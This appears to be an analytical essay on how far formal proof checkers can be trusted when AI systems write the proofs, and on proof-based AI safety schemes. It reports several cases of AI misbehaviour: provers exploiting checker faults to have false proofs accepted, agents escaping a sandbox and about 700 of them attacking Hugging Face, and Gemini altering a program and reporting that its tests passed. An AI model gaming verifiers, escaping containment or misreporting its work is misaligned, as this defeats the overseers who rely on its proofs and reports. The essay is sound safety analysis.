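- **Someone reads the proof closely.** This is unreliable even for ordinary mathematics. Adams notes that a false proof of the four colour theorem, which is true, escaped notice for 11 years. He also printed a lemma from the formal Kepler proof that he had altered to make it false, along with a script that still proved it in HOL Light, and challenged experts to work out how.
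- **A repaired checker rejects the old proof.** This works well, but only if someone runs it.

In *Talk on Formal Verification*, Carneiro (2016) pointed out in reply to Paulson that people usually demonstrate a bug in a prover by proving a contradiction. This shows that the checker has a fault, but not whether any published theorem relies on it. Rocq's list of critical bugs does not record this either.

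Maintaining a large, active library in effect checks whether its proofs rely on known kernel bugs. Mathlib's maintainers keep moving it to new versions of Lean, so repaired kernels have rechecked it, and several other kernels also accept it. If an important part of Mathlib had relied on one of the known bugs, someone would very probably have noticed. The evidence is weaker for projects not updated since they were finished. Adams wrote in 2016 that the formal proofs of the four colour theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem and the Kepler conjecture had received little or no independent scrutiny.

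### What a clean record shows about honest mistakes

Suppose that a checker wrongly accepts an honest author's proof with some fixed probability p. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) counts more than 100,000 theorems proved in Lean. If each were a separate trial with no failure, the bound would be about one in 33,000.

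In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the same rule, the 95% upper bound is higher, at three per million miles, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. They also warn that the record may stop being a good guide if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

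Theorems in a library are much less informative than miles on a road. They are not independent, because thousands of them use the same tactics and kinds of definition and so test the same parts of the kernel. If 100,000 theorems amount to only 300 different tests, the bound on the failure rate is 1%. Nobody has confirmed that the kernel was right to accept each theorem, so a clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. Library authors also mostly chose statements they already knew to be true, which would hide many of a faulty kernel's mistakes. An AI may also write proofs quite unlike those in the library.

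The kinds of bugs found so far are better evidence of the remaining risk than the number of theorems checked. The Lean kernel bugs of summer 2026 all required deliberately constructed input, so an honest author is probably far more likely to misstate a theorem than to have an invalid proof accepted.

This argument does not apply to someone who is trying to find a bug. For example, tests of the compression library lean-zip included 105 million runs without a memory fault in the library's own code. Treated as independent trials, these runs give an upper bound of about one in 35 million on the chance of such a fault per run, but the bound holds only for the kind of input that the testing programs generated, and an attacker can choose a different kind.

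### What happens when an AI keeps trying

If each attempt to get a false proof accepted has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a chance of one in a million per attempt:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one accepted false proof |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

An AI in training might make a million proof attempts, far more than anyone writing proofs by hand ever will. Training also makes successful tricks more common. Suppose a trick that exploits a fault in the checker first appears in one attempt in a million, and each round of training makes it 10% more frequent because the checker accepts it. After 100 rounds, it would appear in about one attempt in 70. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fault too rare to matter for people can become routine for a model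 trained against the same checker.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. DeepSeek's prover is the clearest real example. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's own team reported the exploit. The system in that paper takes its reward from a server that compiles proof attempts in parallel, and the paper calls for auditing proofs at the kernel level.

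A proof that must pass several checkers is a harder target, but AI agents have combined separate faults before. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment in July 2026. The agents escaped through the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents chained several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It would therefore be unwise to assume that an AI under similar pressure could not use one file to exploit faults in two kernels.

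*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof will fool experts. Max wins if such a proof appears within a year, passes comparator, and is examined by at least two experienced Lean programmers who need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw can be either a soundness bug or a subtly wrong statement.

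Max expects training to produce models that cheat in ways people can't easily see. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch it. An exported proof can't run code, so they can load it safely and examine it in many ways. For example, Lean's elaborator rejects the malformed type from the Collatz "disproof" when it is written back out as ordinary source code. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, and admits his analysis barely covers wrong statements.

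Thomas's case is persuasive for a famous result that experts are eager to examine. But most people who receive AI proofs won't have two experts available for two days, so even a win for Thomas would reassure them only modestly.

### From prior doubt to doubt after an accepted proof

An accepted proof reduces doubt about a theorem, but the remaining doubt depends partly on how plausible the theorem was beforehand. All rates in the following example are illustrative.

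Suppose an AI works on a million statements that experts consider 90% likely to be true. It finds an accepted proof for 30% of the true ones. A fault in the checker also lets through a proof for one in every 10,000 false ones.

1. There are 900,000 true statements, so the AI gets 270,000 accepted proofs of true statements.
2. There are 100,000 false statements, so it gets 10 accepted proofs of false statements.
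3. An accepted proof therefore has a chance of 10 in 270,010, or about one in 27,000, of being a proof of a false statement.

In general, if d is the doubt beforehand, a is the chance of an accepted proof when the statement is true, and b is the chance when it is false, then:

```
doubt afterwards = d × b / (d × b + (1 − d) × a)
```

In the table, a stays at 30% and the other two numbers vary. The higher value of b represents an AI that searches for faults in the checker.

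| Statement | Doubt beforehand (d) | Accepted if false (b) | Doubt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Plausible | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 270 |
| Almost certainly false | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| Almost certainly false | 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 97% |

The last row resembles the Collatz "disproof". Few mathematicians believed the conjecture was false, so a fault in the checkers was more likely than a real disproof. The Kepler conjecture is at the other extreme. According to Adams, its referees said after five years that they were 99% certain of the original proof. With a prior doubt of 1% and the lower value of b, the doubt remaining after a formal proof was accepted would be about one in 300,000.

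This calculation concerns the formal statement, which may not match the theorem that the recipient cares about. Suppose the chance of a mismatch is 2%. If there is a mismatch, the proof provides no evidence for the intended theorem, and the original 10% doubt remains. This adds 2% × 10%, or one in 500, to the recipient's doubt. For a plausible theorem and an honest author, this is more than 50 times the risk from the checker. If the AI searches for faults, the checker contributes about one in 270 and becomes the larger risk.

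The recipient should estimate the 2% after seeing the proof, not before, because a surprisingly easy proof makes a mistranslation more likely.

### Mathematical results and software guarantees

A theorem in pure mathematics concerns objects that the formal definitions describe completely. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls the difference between a formal model and the world the "model gap", and argues that this gap can effectively disappear when the task is only to check a proof within a formal system. The remaining risks are that the statement is wrong or the checker is faulty. Mathematicians can also usually reverse a mistake by withdrawing the theorem and looking for the results that used it.

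A proof about software has the same risks, plus the model gap. The proof is about a mathematical description of the program and the machine, which may omit something important. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that a proof about a chip's design applies to the manufactured and installed chip only if the design represents it accurately. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program changes data in one part of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing another part, which an ordinary model of memory does not allow.

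An AI can widen the gap by proving something about a different program. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it passed. An AI asked for a proof could do the same, so the recipient needs to check that the program in the theorem is the one that will run.

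Software has the advantage that people can run it and compare its behaviour with the model. Past tests of verified software have mostly found faults in unproved code and false assumptions about networks, disks and memory. For someone deciding whether to deploy a verified program, a day spent testing that code and those assumptions will usually reduce the risk more than rechecking the proof with another kernel.

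### Using a proof as evidence that an AI is safe

Some researchers want to use proof checking to control untrusted AI systems. A proof can show that a system is safe against every attack, but a finite number of passed tests cannot. Kang and Kim explain that one working exploit proves a program unsafe, while the claim that no exploit exists covers infinitely many cases. They also show that if an AI tries a limited number of possible exploits on each program and calls the program safe when none works, it will be wrong about infinitely many programs, however well it chooses the exploits. This result does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

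Tegmark and Omohundro propose the following arrangement:

1. People write a formal specification of safe behaviour, with help from AI.
2. An untrusted AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted checker verifies the proof.
4. Secure hardware refuses to run any program without an accepted proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker. The AI's motives don't matter in this scheme, because even a very powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". They point out that a checker for Metamath, one of the simplest proof systems, takes only 300 lines of Python.

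Dalrymple and colleagues develop this into a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. People would have to understand only the few hundred lines of the checker, not the AI or the proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of work as a priority.

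The framework allows for an imperfect world model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 10,000 steps, this bound is 99% if the error rate is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in 10,000, even with a perfect checker.

#### The critics' case

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure, so even perfect software proofs would leave about 80% of that risk.

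The essay also questions whether anyone can model the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, the buyer would have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the proof's description, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes.

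A commenter objected that this criticism applies to a stronger proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating the human body. The objection is fair, but a narrower theorem gives less protection, because a synthesiser that cannot make any pathogen on a list may still make a dangerous one that is not on the list.

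Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general criticism by arguing that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because people might not be able to inspect the AI's model. They acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to include human behaviour.

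The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker thinks developers who built only AI for this purpose, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

#### What 2026 changes

The advocates were right that proofs would become much easier to produce. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro said the two really hard steps were writing verified code and writing its proof, and cited a system that could prove 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems. AI has since produced formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and, in November 2026, of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda, partly because AI coding agents could make it practical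 on a large scale. The Hugging Face attack also supports the advocates' view that testing a sandbox is not enough.

Their confidence in the checker has held up less well. No AI can prove a false theorem from consistent rules, but AI systems have repeatedly made real checkers accept false proofs. The kernels that people use for large proofs are also much longer than 300 lines. A checker that small might be safer, but a program would have to translate the safety proof into its simple format, and could change the statement in the process.

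Verified kernels such as con-leche are a better answer, but Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof, which breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI should not write the checker. This is probably acceptable for mathematics, since older kernels accept what appears to be con-leche's correctness proof. It is harder to accept if the proof concerns the safety of Claude or a successor, because the AI being assessed would have helped build the checker. People could reduce this problem by requiring the proof to pass a checker that a different group wrote without that AI's help.

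The critics' main objection was that a theorem may not describe the real world accurately, and none of these advances solves that problem. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* predicted that AI would help much more with proving theorems than with modelling and specification, and the record so far fits that prediction. A proof is therefore most useful for a narrow claim about software, such as that a sandbox program never gives an agent access to a particular file. *AI Security Priorities* similarly argues that formal verification can't eliminate all risks but can greatly reduce the number of ways AI agents could exploit a system. A proof that an AI will never harm anyone would depend almost entirely on its definition of harm and its model of people.

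### Ranking the remaining sources of error

The table ranks the sources of error for a recipient who has followed the recommended checking procedure, with 1 as the most likely. "Hardware" means the machine that checks the proof, while the machine that runs a verified program is counted as part of the model of the world. The rankings are judgements rather than measurements, and are based on the recorded failures.

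| Source of error | Mathematical result, honest author | Mathematical result, AI that searches for faults | Software guarantee | Proof that an AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model of the world | Does not apply | Does not apply | 1 | 1 |
| Checker | 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Runtime | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In mathematics, wrong statements rank first among the remaining risks because they are common even when everyone is honest, and no kernel can detect them. For software, errors in the model of the world rank above them, since false assumptions about the environment caused most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. For a proof that an AI is safe, the model must also cover people and institutions, which nobody knows how to describe precisely.

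Checker faults are well documented in every major system. Agda, another proof assistant based on dependent types, had 74 closed and nine open reports labelled as proofs of `False` when *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* appeared. Mistakes in the statement are by far the largest risk when the author is honest, and checker faults come second. Checker faults could become the largest risk if the author is an AI that searches for them, especially if the recipient wrote the statement carefully but ran only one kernel.

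Runtime faults rank lower because most need either very unusual input or a proof that relies on compiled code, as Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. The recommended procedure already guards against both by using a kernel with a different runtime and checking the axiom list.

Adams considers errors in the supporting software and hardware extremely unlikely to matter in practice. His judgement about software looks too optimistic after the runtime faults of 2026. His judgement about hardware still seems right for random errors, and no false theorem seems to have come from a faulty processor or memory chip. But a hostile program might cause hardware errors deliberately, as in a Rowhammer attack. Checking only the exported proof, on a machine that has never run the AI's code, removes most of the opportunity for such an attack.
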